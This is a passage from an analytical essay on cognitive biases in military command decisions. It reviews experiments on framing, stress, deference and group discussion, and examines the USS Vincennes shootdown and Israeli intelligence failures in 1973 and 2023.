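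Two commanders with the same temperament and the same information could therefore disagree because they measure gains and losses from different reference points. Roblyer (2009) built a model of targeting decisions on this idea, in which people weigh the same military benefit and civilian casualties differently when they are winning than when they are losing. In *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, Winger (2017) argued that civilian and military leaders have different reference points in the same crisis because their responsibilities differ, so they assess its risks differently and recommend competing policies. His case is the crisis of 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over trimming a tree in the zone between the two Koreas. However, historians have to infer leaders' reference points from what they said and recommended, and it is easy to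 find a reference point that fits a known recommendation.

### Do military people follow the theory?

*Do military decision makers behave as predicted by prospect theory?* (Haerem, Kuvaas and colleagues, 2011) tests the theory on members of the armed forces. Officers could depart from it in two ways. They might choose the gamble more often than civilians do, whether the options are worded as gains or as losses, which would show a taste for risk. Or they might make the same choice under both wordings, which would show that framing does not affect them. Distinguishing the two requires testing both wordings.

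Results on how wording affects military and security personnel are mixed. Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* describes a study, published in 2014, of 36 agents from an unnamed US federal agency. Across 30 decisions, including the disease problem, wording affected the agents more than it affected college students or other adults, and the agents were more confident in their choices. The Navy officers in the 2001 ship-defence simulation showed no framing effect, although the order of information did change their judgments. Perhaps a detailed simulator gives officers much more information to use than the phrasing alone.

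Mathematical training may also affect how much a problem's wording influences people. *Education and Decision-Making*, a Chinese experiment, found that wording influenced economics and finance students on one problem but not on another. It compared them with Chinese military students in an earlier experiment, who had less mathematical training and were influenced by the wording of both problems. Because the groups came from separate studies, they may have differed in other ways.

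Commanders also decide for other people, which could make them more detached or more careful. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested this in four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian civilians, including financial advisers and leaders in a municipality and a hospital. Each participant faced the same choice under both wordings, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Participants took more risk under the loss wording in all four experiments, and deciding for someone else made no consistent difference. Most of the problems concerned pensions, layoffs or pay, so the results are weak evidence about choices between lives. They do make it less plausible that responsibility for others protects a leader from the effect of wording.

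People's jobs may affect how they respond to the wording. *Choice Under Risk* (Hill, Kusev and van Schaik, 2019) compared 60 people in safety-critical work, such as police officers, ambulance workers and public transport drivers, with 60 white-collar workers, such as investment bankers. The safety-critical workers behaved as the theory predicts, and their odds of choosing the gamble doubled when the problem concerned losses, while the white-collar workers' odds halved. A marketing company recruited the participants, who did the tasks online, and soldiers were not sampled as a group. If officers resemble ambulance workers more than bankers, a briefing about lives saved should make them cautious.

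Hayden and Thomas (1982), in *Risk, Decision Frames, and Experience*, gave about 300 US Army officers a questionnaire about combat, money and careers. The officers took more risk in the combat questions than in the financial ones, and senior officers tended to take more than junior ones. Hayden and Thomas suggested that the Army may prefer to promote risk seekers, but officers may also become more willing to take risks with experience. They could not tell which explanation was right because they surveyed officers of different ranks at one time and did not follow anyone through a career.

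### What commanders did when the threat changed

A Norwegian simulation resembles the work of a headquarters more closely than any of these questionnaires do. In *Effect of changing threat conditions on police and military commanders' preferences*, Mattingsdal, Johnsen and Espevik (2023) asked 59 military and 43 police commanders to run a national headquarters during a simulated attack on Norway that mixed violent and non-violent methods. The commanders had served for an average of 22 years. Each worked alone through the same 54 missions in the same order. The first 18 took place in peacetime, the next 18 after a royal decree declared war, and the last 18 after another decree ended it.

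For each mission, the commanders marked one 10-centimetre line to show how offensive their forces should be and another to show how urgent the mission was. The middle of the first line meant holding the status quo. The average mark per mission, for both groups combined, was as follows.

| Phase | Offensiveness | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| War | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| After the war | 6.7 | 7.3 |

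Even in peacetime, the commanders leaned towards the offensive end of the line. In war, both the police and the military commanders became more offensive and gave missions higher urgency. The police gave missions higher urgency than the military in all three phases. They were also more offensive overall, although the two groups did not differ reliably in war. After the war, the police returned to their peacetime level of offensiveness, while the military commanders became more defensive than before it.

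The wartime rise should not be read as a new taste for risk. The decree changed what the forces could lawfully do, and an offensive choice is not necessarily a gamble, since a passive posture can be riskier. Everyone did the missions in the same order, so practice may also have contributed. Mattingsdal and colleagues were testing social cognitive theory, not prospect theory. Social cognitive theory explains behaviour partly by people's confidence in skills they already have.

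Two experts, one from the police and one from the military, scored each decision without knowing how the experiment worked. Their ratings of the commanders' choices of posture were highest in war and did not differ reliably between the two groups in any phase. The military commanders' greater restraint therefore did not clearly make their choices better or worse. The experts could give only three grades, so they could have missed a small difference.

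*Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes a moral dilemma in which soldiers and civilians differed more. Participants imagined commanding a deployed force and decided whether to let civilians fleeing shelling into the camp. About 80% of the military participants refused, while the civilian participants were about evenly divided. The military participants tended to justify such choices by the longer-term effects on the deployment. Refusing could be called cautious on behalf of the mission, but the refugees would have borne the risk, so whether a choice counts as cautious depends partly on whose losses one considers.

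### Paying to remove one danger completely

Some people will accept greater overall damage to eliminate one part of it, which psychologists call zero-risk bias. In *Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*, a 2025 presentation from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Livingston, Decker and colleagues gave participants a problem about a sandstorm due to hit two bases. There are not enough protective covers for all the tanks, and the staff offer three ways to distribute them.

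| Option | Tanks disabled at Base Charlie | Tanks disabled at Base Delta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the covers evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Favour Delta | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Protect Charlie completely | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A person who protects Charlie completely gives up two extra tanks to have one base with no losses. That could make sense if Charlie had to fight the next day and Delta did not, but nothing in the problem suggests this.

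In laboratory tests of three biases, many participants, though not a majority, chose the options that indicated a bias. Those who gave the intuitive wrong answers on a short reasoning test were more likely to pick the zero-risk option, so at least some of these choices probably reflect haste rather than a considered wish for safety. Another of the biases was the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more appealing because it lies between two others. On about a third of those trials, participants were deliberately looking for a balance or a middle choice. A commander who picks the middle of three plans may look prudent, but which plan is in the middle depends on the alternatives the staff presented.

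Livingston and colleagues analysed the participants' gender and education but did not identify who they were or whether any had served in the military. Some questions had a military setting, while others concerned an office network or a bus company. The results show that people can make this error about tanks, but not how often commanders would make it.

### Are armed forces cautious as institutions?

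Officers often complain that armies avoid risk. *Risk Aversion* (Westerdahl, 2011), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, examined how American and Swedish officers perceive the problem and listed "safety addiction" among its subjects. Another analysis concluded that the Army's rules on risk management reserve too much for senior officers and are risk-averse, which discourages the initiative that the Army says it wants. These are reasons to take the complaint seriously, but officers' perceptions don't measure how cautious commanders are. Officers who see a superior reject a bold plan may not know what the superior knew.

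The complaint about excessive caution may still be right, even though the experiments seem to count against it. The officers of 1982 took more risk in combat questions than in financial ones, and the Norwegian commanders leaned towards offensive action even in peacetime. But an institution can be timid even if its members are not, because a commander and an army face different gambles.

Suppose 20 brigades each have the choice between keeping six companies for certain and an even chance of keeping ten or four. If all take the certain plan, the army keeps 120 companies. If all gamble, it keeps 140 on average and has only about a 6% chance of keeping fewer than 120, provided the brigades succeed or fail independently. The army should therefore want them to gamble. But each commander who gambles has a 50% chance of losing six companies out of ten. A commander who expects an inquiry after such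 a loss, and little credit for success, may choose the certain plan even while judging the odds correctly and having no particular dislike of risk. Brigades fighting the same enemy may also all fail for the same reason, which would give the army more reason for caution than these figures suggest.

Fear of blame could also distort the estimate. An intelligence officer may lose some credibility by predicting an attack that never comes, but may lose the job by missing a real one. The officer therefore has a motive to report a 30% chance of attack when the evidence supports 15%, and readers cannot tell whether fear, habit or good judgment produced the figure.

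The experiments cannot measure this, because no participant stood to lose a career or had to answer for real deaths. People may take more risks with hypothetical soldiers than with their own, or pay less attention to the numbers. Personnel files and investigation reports would be better evidence. A researcher could use them to compare what happened to commanders whose risky plans failed and to those who let a good opportunity pass. The second group would be hard to find, because an attack that nobody ordered causes no casualties and seldom leads to an inquiry.

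## Do danger, time pressure and teamwork make the biases worse?

Most of the officers in the experiments described so far worked in safety, without much time pressure, and alone or in pairs. A staff in battle is a large group of tired people with little time. Researchers have tested some of these conditions in the laboratory, usually one at a time, and not all of the results show more bias.

### The last drone flight

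In October 2004 the Singapore Armed Forces ran a four-day experiment on confirmation bias with 96 graduates of their command and staff college, most of them majors (Chia, 2005, *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams*). The first two days were a pilot, and the results come from the 48 officers who took part in the last two.

The officers sat round a conference table in teams of four. Each played a battalion commander in an armoured brigade whose commander had just died in action. A map of 64 squares showed some enemy tanks, and the scenario encouraged the officers to think that these were the only ones and that their own side had more. The team had one drone flight left before deciding whether to attack or withdraw, and the drone could photograph ten squares. Each officer chose ten alone, and then the team agreed on ten. The teams did this several times with variations on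 the scenario, without being told what the drone would have found, and produced 144 individual plans and 36 team plans.

Chia scored each plan from −10 to 10. A plan scored 10 if it put all its emphasis on the tanks already on the map, and −10 if it put all of it on places where undetected tanks might be. Any score above zero counted as confirmation bias. Moving one photograph from the known tanks to somewhere else lowers the score by about two points.

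| Position of the known tanks | Mean score of individual plans | Approximate share of the flight spent on the known tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Near | above 6 | 80% |
| Far | just above 2 | 60% |
| All 144 plans | 3.78 | 69% |

The mean of 3.78 is clearly above zero. The 144 plans came from only 48 officers, so they are not independent. But even if each officer's plans were identical, the test statistic would fall only from the reported 5.53 to about 3.2, still much larger than chance would normally produce.

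A score of zero assumes that an unbiased officer would divide the flight equally between known and possible tanks, but the scenario gives no reason for this. Later in the same paper, when judging the team plans, Chia assumed that devoting 70% of the flight to the known tanks would be adequate. That equals a score of 4, almost exactly the officers' average.

The value of searching elsewhere depends on how well the officers can guess where hidden tanks would be. Suppose there is an even chance that a second tank company is hiding in one of 50 unobserved squares. Ten photographs of those squares would have only a 10% chance of showing it, and if they showed nothing, the chance that it exists would fall from 50% to about 44%. If woods and roads narrow the hiding places to 12 squares, ten photographs would have about a 42% chance of showing the company, and finding nothing would cut the chance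 that it exists to 14%. The index gives the same score to an officer who neglected a useful search and one who declined a search that was unlikely to help.

More than 40 of the 144 plans scored at or near the maximum of 10, and these are harder to defend. The officers had to decide whether to attack, which depended on whether the enemy had more tanks than the map showed, and a flight over only the known tanks could not reveal any others. Such a flight would make sense only if the officers doubted the original sightings, and the scenario encouraged them to trust those sightings.

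Chia does mention an earlier study that used a better standard. Tolcott's team let intelligence analysts choose what information to request, and Chia reports that they consistently requested information that would confirm their hypothesis instead of what would best reduce their uncertainty. This seems to conflict with Tolcott's own later report that analysts who chose their information attended more to contrary evidence. Both findings could be true, since a person may ask a poor question and still take the answer seriously.

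### Were the officers with nearby tanks under stress?

Chia used the nearness of the tanks as a proxy for stress and concluded that stress made confirmation bias worse. The difference between near and far is probably real, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The F statistic compares the gap between the two conditions with the scatter of scores within them. With a gap of about four points and the reported scatter, F should be roughly 22. Chia reports 94.69, which would require a gap of more than eight points. Dividing 22 by three, to allow for the three plans that each officer made on average, gives about 7, which is still statistically significant by the usual standard.

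The larger problem is that moving the tanks closer changes the tactical situation as well as any stress the officers feel. Nearby tanks can attack sooner, and a mistake about their number or direction is more dangerous, so even a calm officer would want a closer look at them. The paper did not measure stress, and a symbol a few squares nearer on a laptop probably did not frighten a major much. Chia's view that stress would multiply the effect many times over in real operations is a guess.

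The idea that stress narrows attention is much older. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses, beginning with the peripheral ones. On this account, moderate stress can help by shutting out distractions, but stress does harm once it shuts out relevant cues. The Singapore officers' concentration on nearby tanks fits the theory, but sensible priorities could explain it equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to frighten some officers but not others while giving both groups the same map.

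### The threat of tear gas

A US Navy experiment came closer to this. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, told some of 78 male students at a Navy technical school that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room while they worked, as in a training drill they knew and disliked. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, but no gas came. These students also believed that only their own final score would count for the team.

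Each student worked with a partner whom he saw on a screen, introduced either as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked him, or as Seaman Webster, whom he outranked. The pair looked at 25 slides and judged which of the two chequered patterns on each contained more white. The student chose, saw the partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The slides had no right answer, and the experimenters had arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. They counted how often the student kept his first choice after a disagreement.

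| Student's position | No stress | Expecting tear gas |
|---|---|---|
| Outranked by partner | 57% | 41% |
| Outranked partner | 73% | 60% |

The experiment tested a common belief that authority becomes more concentrated under threat, with juniors deferring more and leaders listening less. The juniors did defer more, but the seniors also listened more, by nearly the same amount.

Whether each change was an improvement depends on where the men started. Rank probably has nothing to do with skill at judging chequered patterns, so after a disagreement neither man had a reason to prefer his own choice or his partner's. The seniors had overrated their own judgment, and stress moved them towards weighing both choices equally. The juniors were already close to doing so, and under stress they gave their partners' choices more weight than their own.

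The juniors' change matters more for a staff, because it can make a headquarters agree without making its judgement more accurate. Suppose three officers judge independently whether the attack will come in the south, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority view will be right 78% of the time. If the two juniors instead adopt the senior officer's view, the three will be right only 70% of the time, but the commander will probably find them more convincing because they are unanimous.

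Some evidence from cockpits suggests that this deference can be dangerous. Driskell and Salas describe a 1971 study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach of a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer didn't take over.

### What does haste do?

Time pressure is easier to create in a laboratory than fear, but its effects are easy to mistake for bias, because people who run out of time may keep a first impression merely because they have seen little else. Suppose the brigade's staff is 70% sure of a southern attack and three independent reports arrive, each three times as likely if the attack is coming in the north. A staff that reads all three should lower its estimate of a southern attack to 8%, while a staff with time for only one should lower it to 44%. The second staff might seem to be clinging to its belief,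 although it correctly weighed the report it read.

In 1997 Paul Lehner, one of Tolcott's partners in the 1989 experiment, and several colleagues published a study of teams in a simulated command task. The teams had learned set decision procedures, some of which went against known biases. As time pressure increased, the teams tended to drift from these procedures towards what came naturally. This suggests that a procedure meant to correct a bias may fail when a staff is busiest, unless people have practised it until it feels natural.

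Teams can also absorb a good deal of pressure before their work suffers. Adelman, Miller and colleagues (2003), in *Using Brunswikian theory and a longitudinal design to study how hierarchical teams*, gradually increased the pace of a task for three-person teams of cadets. At first the teams kept up by working faster, sending one another information without waiting for a request, and leaving some things out. Each team's performance eventually fell, but the pace at which this happened differed between teams, as did their ways of coping. The researchers measured only how well the teams performed, so the results don't show which bias, if any, caused the decline.

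*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage epidemic exercise with experienced civilian crisis analysts and decision-makers. The participants received biased data that misrepresented where infections and treatment capacity were. Analysts sometimes noticed this but failed to correct it because they prioritised quick results. The decision-makers then relied on the flawed products, and confirmation bias helped keep the early conclusions in place at later stages.

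This was a small exploratory study, but the same thing could happen in a brigade headquarters. Most reports may have come from the south because most patrols went there. An intelligence officer who knows this but has ten minutes before the briefing may show the map anyway, and the commander will see a southern cluster without being told that it partly reflects where the patrols went. A test of the officer's reasoning would find no bias, because the officer understood the problem.

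Stress may also make teams work together less well. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, concluded that stress harms performance partly by weakening people's sense that the task belongs to the team and not only to them. When they controlled for this loss, the effect of stress on performance was much smaller. Ellis (2003), in *The Effects of Acute Stressors on Transactive Memory and Shared Mental Models*, found that temporary project teams under more stress developed less transactive memory (knowledge of who knows what) and less of a shared mental model (a common understanding of the work). This accounted for at least part of their poorer performance.

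### Does a group correct its members?

A staff can misjudge its evidence if it forgets who knows what. Suppose three officers start with no opinion about where the attack will come. All three have seen the same report of radio traffic, which is three times as likely if the attack is coming in the south. Each has also seen a different small sign that is twice as likely if the attack is coming in the north. Based only on what they have seen themselves, each officer should be 60% confident in the south. But the four reports together give odds of 3 to 8 for the south, or 27%. If the officers vote without sharing their signs, they will unanimously choose the south, even though their combined evidence favors the north.

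Psychologists call situations like this hidden profiles, and Garold Stasser and William Titus began testing them in 1985. Groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. In the example, the radio traffic would come up repeatedly, and each officer might decide a single odd sign in the north was not worth mentioning.

Discussion can also raise confidence without adding evidence. If three officers have read the same reports and each is 70% sure of the south, the group should also be 70% sure. If each officer treats the other two opinions as independent evidence, the three together will seem to justify 93%, which would be correct if the officers had started from even odds and reached 70% from entirely separate reports. An officer therefore needs to know what a colleague's opinion is based on before deciding how much weight to give it.

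Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, describes an experiment on whether working together reduces confirmation bias. The 27 participants were mostly young adults, students from Stanford and the Palo Alto Research Center in California. They worked on the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had set off a spark, and that the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others.

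The experimenters first gave each participant a favourite among the three causes by assigning a role, as a Navy, FBI or laboratory expert, and arranging the early evidence to support that cause. But over the whole session, the 80 items of evidence supported the three causes equally, so someone who weighed them all fairly should have ended at about 33% for each. This balance avoids a problem in Tolcott's experiment, where some of the analysts' growing confidence was justified.

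Some participants worked alone and others in groups of three, whose members favoured either the same hypothesis or three different ones. Group members sat in separate rooms, communicated by chat and could look at one another's tables of evidence. Everyone used CACHE, a computer version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and gave their own percentages at the end of each of four rounds.

| Working arrangement | Belief in the favourite after the first round | Belief at the end |
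|---|---|---|
| Three people with the same favourite | 57% | 72% |
| Three people with different favourites | 56% | 47% |
| Alone | 62% | 41% |

The like-minded groups became more biased as the evidence became more balanced. The others moved most of the way towards a fair answer but did not reach it. *The CACHE Study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), the published account of the work, drew the same conclusion.

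The groups differed most clearly in how important they thought the items supporting a cause were. Everyone tended to overrate items that favoured their own first choice, but the like-minded groups did so most. The like-minded groups also seem to have read less, opening about 35 full items each against about 46 in the mixed groups, though the computer logs were incomplete. The groups did not differ much in their willingness to look at unwelcome evidence. Participants entered about 69% of the items that supported some cause and 69% of those that counted against one.

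Disagreement apparently prevented the harm that agreement did, but the mixed groups did no better than people working alone. Members of both kinds of group tended to say they had too little time, while people working alone thought the time was about right. A headquarters that puts three analysts on one question may find that they feel rushed and do no better than one analyst working alone.

The experiment had only three groups of each kind, and the statistical tests mostly treated nine people as independent cases, although groupmates had read one another's work. One very stubborn group could have produced much of the difference. The method for inducing bias may also matter, because someone told to think like an FBI expert for an hour has less at stake in the theory than an intelligence officer who has briefed it to a general.

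Joshua Kertzer and colleagues found much less benefit from diversity in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They ran three large group experiments on biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive: reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it; the tendency to assume that an opponent's harmful act was deliberate; and the willingness to gamble when facing losses, which prospect theory predicts. Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals, and having a leader rather than deciding as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to fail to agree.

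The two sets of results are compatible because the kind of error matters. In the Iowa experiment, the members of a mixed group erred in different directions, so one person's favourite was a check on another's. But if nearly everyone in a group reads an opponent's accident as an attack, people of different ages, ranks and professions will still make the same mistake, and comparing opinions will only reassure them. A mixed staff is therefore useful when its members read the enemy's plan differently, but a logistics officer and an artillery officer may have absorbed the same reading at the morning briefing.

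### What showing the plans did in Singapore

The Singapore experiment also tested whether teams would correct their members. On the first pilot day, the teams had no help, and observers thought their decisions were biased, especially when one or two people dominated. Many discussions repeated themselves. An officer suggested showing each team where its members' plans differed. The next day, discussions were more focused, but the teams talked only about the differences and ignored the reasons for what they agreed on. Two people can photograph the same square for different reasons, one of which may be poor. The experimenters therefore added a second display that combined all four plans without marking the differences.

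In the formal trials, Chia compared each team's score with the midpoint between its highest and lowest individual scores. Teams with no display ended up close to this midpoint on average, so by this measure discussion neither corrected nor amplified the officers' individual biases. But the average can hide some teams that moved up and others that moved down, and the midpoint is an odd baseline. If three officers score 8 and the fourth scores −6, the midpoint is 1, while the mean is 4.5. A team that scored 1 would have given its one dissenter a great deal of influence.

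The combined display shifted teams slightly towards searching elsewhere. The display of differences lowered scores when the tanks were near and raised them when the tanks were far. Chia judged both shifts to be in the right direction by the 70% standard, but a higher score means more bias as the index measures it. All the average shifts were 1.5 points or smaller, which is less than one photograph out of ten.

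Chia accepted this result at p below 0.25, although the usual limit is 0.05. The paper presents this as a pointer to future work, which is reasonable, but an armed force should not buy a display because of this result. The table also gives an F of 9.30, which would be strong evidence and does not fit that p-value. Dividing 9.30 by the table's error term gives 1.48, which does match a p-value just under 0.25, so the table probably shows an intermediate figure in the wrong column.

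### How close is any of this to battle?

Each experiment includes one or two features of a headquarters at war and leaves out the rest. The Singapore participants were experienced officers working on a military problem, but they faced no enemy who reacted and no consequences. The Navy students probably expected something unpleasant, but their ratings of how excited and panicky they felt differed from those of the unstressed students by less than one point on the questionnaire's scale, and their task was to judge patterns. The Iowa analysts had realistic, conflicting evidence and about an hour and a half to use it, but they were civilians investigating an accident that was already over.

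None of these experiments included days of broken sleep, the death of colleagues, or responsibility for other people's lives. These conditions could make bias worse, but the results don't show by how much, and stress did not always have the expected effect. The Navy seniors listened more when they expected gas, and the cadets coped for some time. A real threat may also make people check things they would otherwise have let pass.

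Armies could use exercises they already run to study time pressure and teamwork. The designers can set how strongly each report supports the enemy's real plan. They could randomly give some headquarters half as much time as others, and have each officer privately write down a probability estimate before the staff meets. Comparing those estimates with the staff's final one, and both with the estimate the reports justify, would show whether time pressure had biased the officers or only deprived them of information, and whether the meeting had helped. The exercises would not show the effect of danger, because the officers would know they were safe from enemy fire.

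## Have these biases caused failures in real operations?

Real operations involve danger that exercises lack, but nobody controls the evidence staffs receive or knows beforehand how much weight each report deserves. Investigators have to judge that afterwards from logs, recordings and the memories of people who may face punishment. Official inquiries have still blamed something like confirmation bias for several disasters.

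### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and the comments of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

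The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and sharp turns at high speed were throwing equipment about the room from which the crew ran the battle. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, which airliners and the military shared.

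| Time (GMT) | What the ship's recordings show | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner takes off, sending a civilian identification code | Radar detects it 47 nautical miles away |
| 06:50 | It is still sending only the civilian code | An operator reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | It is 28 miles away and climbing | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
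| 06:52 | It passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | It is about 15 miles away, still climbing | A petty officer reports that it is descending, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | It is inside its airway at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit it |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved across the screen, but the identification equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. This mistake involved no bias, and it gave the crew a good reason to believe the aircraft was an F-14.

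The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer's own screen would have shown the altitude rising. Testimony and recordings disagreed so sharply that Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and he concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The petty officer was convinced that he was watching an F-14 and seems to have made the evidence fit, which the specialists called "scenario fulfillment". This would be an extreme form of biased interpretation, in which a person changes the data he reports as well as how he interprets them.

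Two of the five decision researchers on a panel that advised Congress also blamed faulty decision making. One cited a 1949 experiment in which people who briefly saw a black jack of diamonds called it an ordinary jack of diamonds. Klein disagreed. In the passages that Collins reproduces, he argues that trained crew members don't distort unambiguous numbers, and that doing so goes beyond explaining away an awkward fact. In his view, the men risked their own lives by waiting until the last moment because they feared making a mistake.

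Fogarty's own report offers a simpler explanation. The petty officer may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have misread his screen and swapped the two. Later researchers suggested that someone had looked up the airliner's old track number, which the system had since given to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. Fogarty had found no sign that another aircraft shared the airliner's number, so the later explanation remains unproven.

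The recordings prove that the petty officer's report was false but don't show why he made it. Expectation may better explain why the mistake went uncorrected. The captain's adviser on air warfare passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him, because he knew the men and had no reason to doubt them. He might have looked if someone had mistakenly reported that an attacking fighter was climbing away, because that would have contradicted what he expected.

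Klein defended the crew using the share of recent challenges that went to Iranian military aircraft, but this base rate leaves out every airliner that a ship recognised without a challenge. Fogarty's report lists ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and eight F-14 patrols from there in the previous eight days. By that count, a departing aircraft was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14, although a patrol may have included several fighters, which would lower the ratio.

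Suppose the crew had started from those odds of 10 to 1 against a fighter, and that the military code was 90 times as likely to appear if the aircraft was an F-14. The code would then have moved the odds to 9 to 1 for a fighter, a probability of 90%. If a steady climb is five times as likely from an airliner, the true altitude would have cut that probability to 64%. If a descent is five times as likely from an attacker, the false report would have raised it from 90% to 98%. With these invented figures, the misplaced code raised the probability of a fighter far more than the false altitude did, but the true altitude would still have given the crew good reason to hesitate.

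Fogarty's superiors disagreed on how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still closing, silent and only minutes away, and he had the letter withdrawn. He mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Fogarty added that the Navy's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed, that the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the ship's large displays could not show altitude.

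According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a second American ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. Its crew was not fighting gunboats, so the ships' different judgments could reflect stress and distraction as much as different ways of weighing evidence.

The errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first account, which described the aircraft as diving and outside its air corridor.

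### Israel's assumptions in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, before Israel had mobilised its reserves. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis now call these assumptions "the conception". The assumption about Egypt rested on good evidence, including material from a highly placed Egyptian source, but President Anwar Sadat decided in late 1972 to go to war without those weapons.

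In 1973, Egypt massed forces on the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, and Syria strengthened its front. On 4 and 5 October, the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of both countries. Israeli intelligence still rated war as unlikely until an Egyptian source explicitly warned of the attack hours before it began.

A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed intelligence officers for clinging to the conception and for explaining away the enemy deployments as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive posture in Syria. It also criticised the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, for promising a warning that he could not be sure of giving. Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost their posts, and military intelligence later set up a devil's advocate unit.

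Some of the scepticism was reasonable, because Egypt had mobilised before without attacking, most recently in the spring of 1973. If ten such build-ups had come to nothing for each one that led to war, a new build-up alone would justify odds of only 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of war. If the Soviet evacuation was ten times as likely before a war as during an exercise, it should have raised the chance to 50%. Analysts could also read the evacuation as a sign of a quarrel between Moscow and its Arab allies, which would make it weaker evidence of war. But even if it was only three times as likely before a war, the chance would be 23%, surely enough to call up more reserves when the country's survival might depend on them.

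Deception and withheld information also contributed to the failure. The Egyptian exercise was a deliberate deception. A lieutenant in Southern Command, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers in the first days of October suggesting that the exercise was a cover for war, and his superior did not pass them on. Historians have also reported that Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were working when he had not switched them on. If so, Elazar was reassured by the silence of devices that were off, and his error came from a false belief about his own army.

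On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. According to summaries of its inquiries that the Israeli army published in February 2025, officers had assumed that Hamas feared another war and preferred to govern Gaza, that it could not cross the border barrier in large numbers, and that intelligence would give warning of any serious attack. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, later known as "Jericho Wall", but officers treated it as an aspiration. According to press reports, an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. During the night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed this and other signs, judged an attack unlikely and left defences along most of the border unchanged.

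Hamas seems to have encouraged the belief that it wanted quiet. It stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Suppose it would have stayed out 90% of the time if it wanted quiet and 80% of the time if it was preparing a surprise. An analyst who began 80% sure that Hamas wanted quiet should have been only about 84% sure after both episodes. An analyst who thought Hamas was three times as likely to stay out if it wanted quiet as if it was preparing a surprise would have been 97% sure.

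The domestic security service, the Shin Bet, published its own summary in March 2025. It admitted its failures but also pointed to government policy, including the flow of Qatari money into Gaza and the long effort to keep the territory quiet. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and judged several inadequate. By the end of that year the government had not appointed a state commission like the one Agranat led, so the published findings came mostly from the organisations that had failed.

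The army's account describes something close to belief persistence, but it does not show how much this contributed to the failure. Officers who underrated what Hamas could physically do might have misjudged its plan even if they had read its intentions correctly. The army had also thinned its forces near Gaza while giving priority to other fronts, so fewer troops were close enough to act on a warning.

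### The drone strike in Kabul

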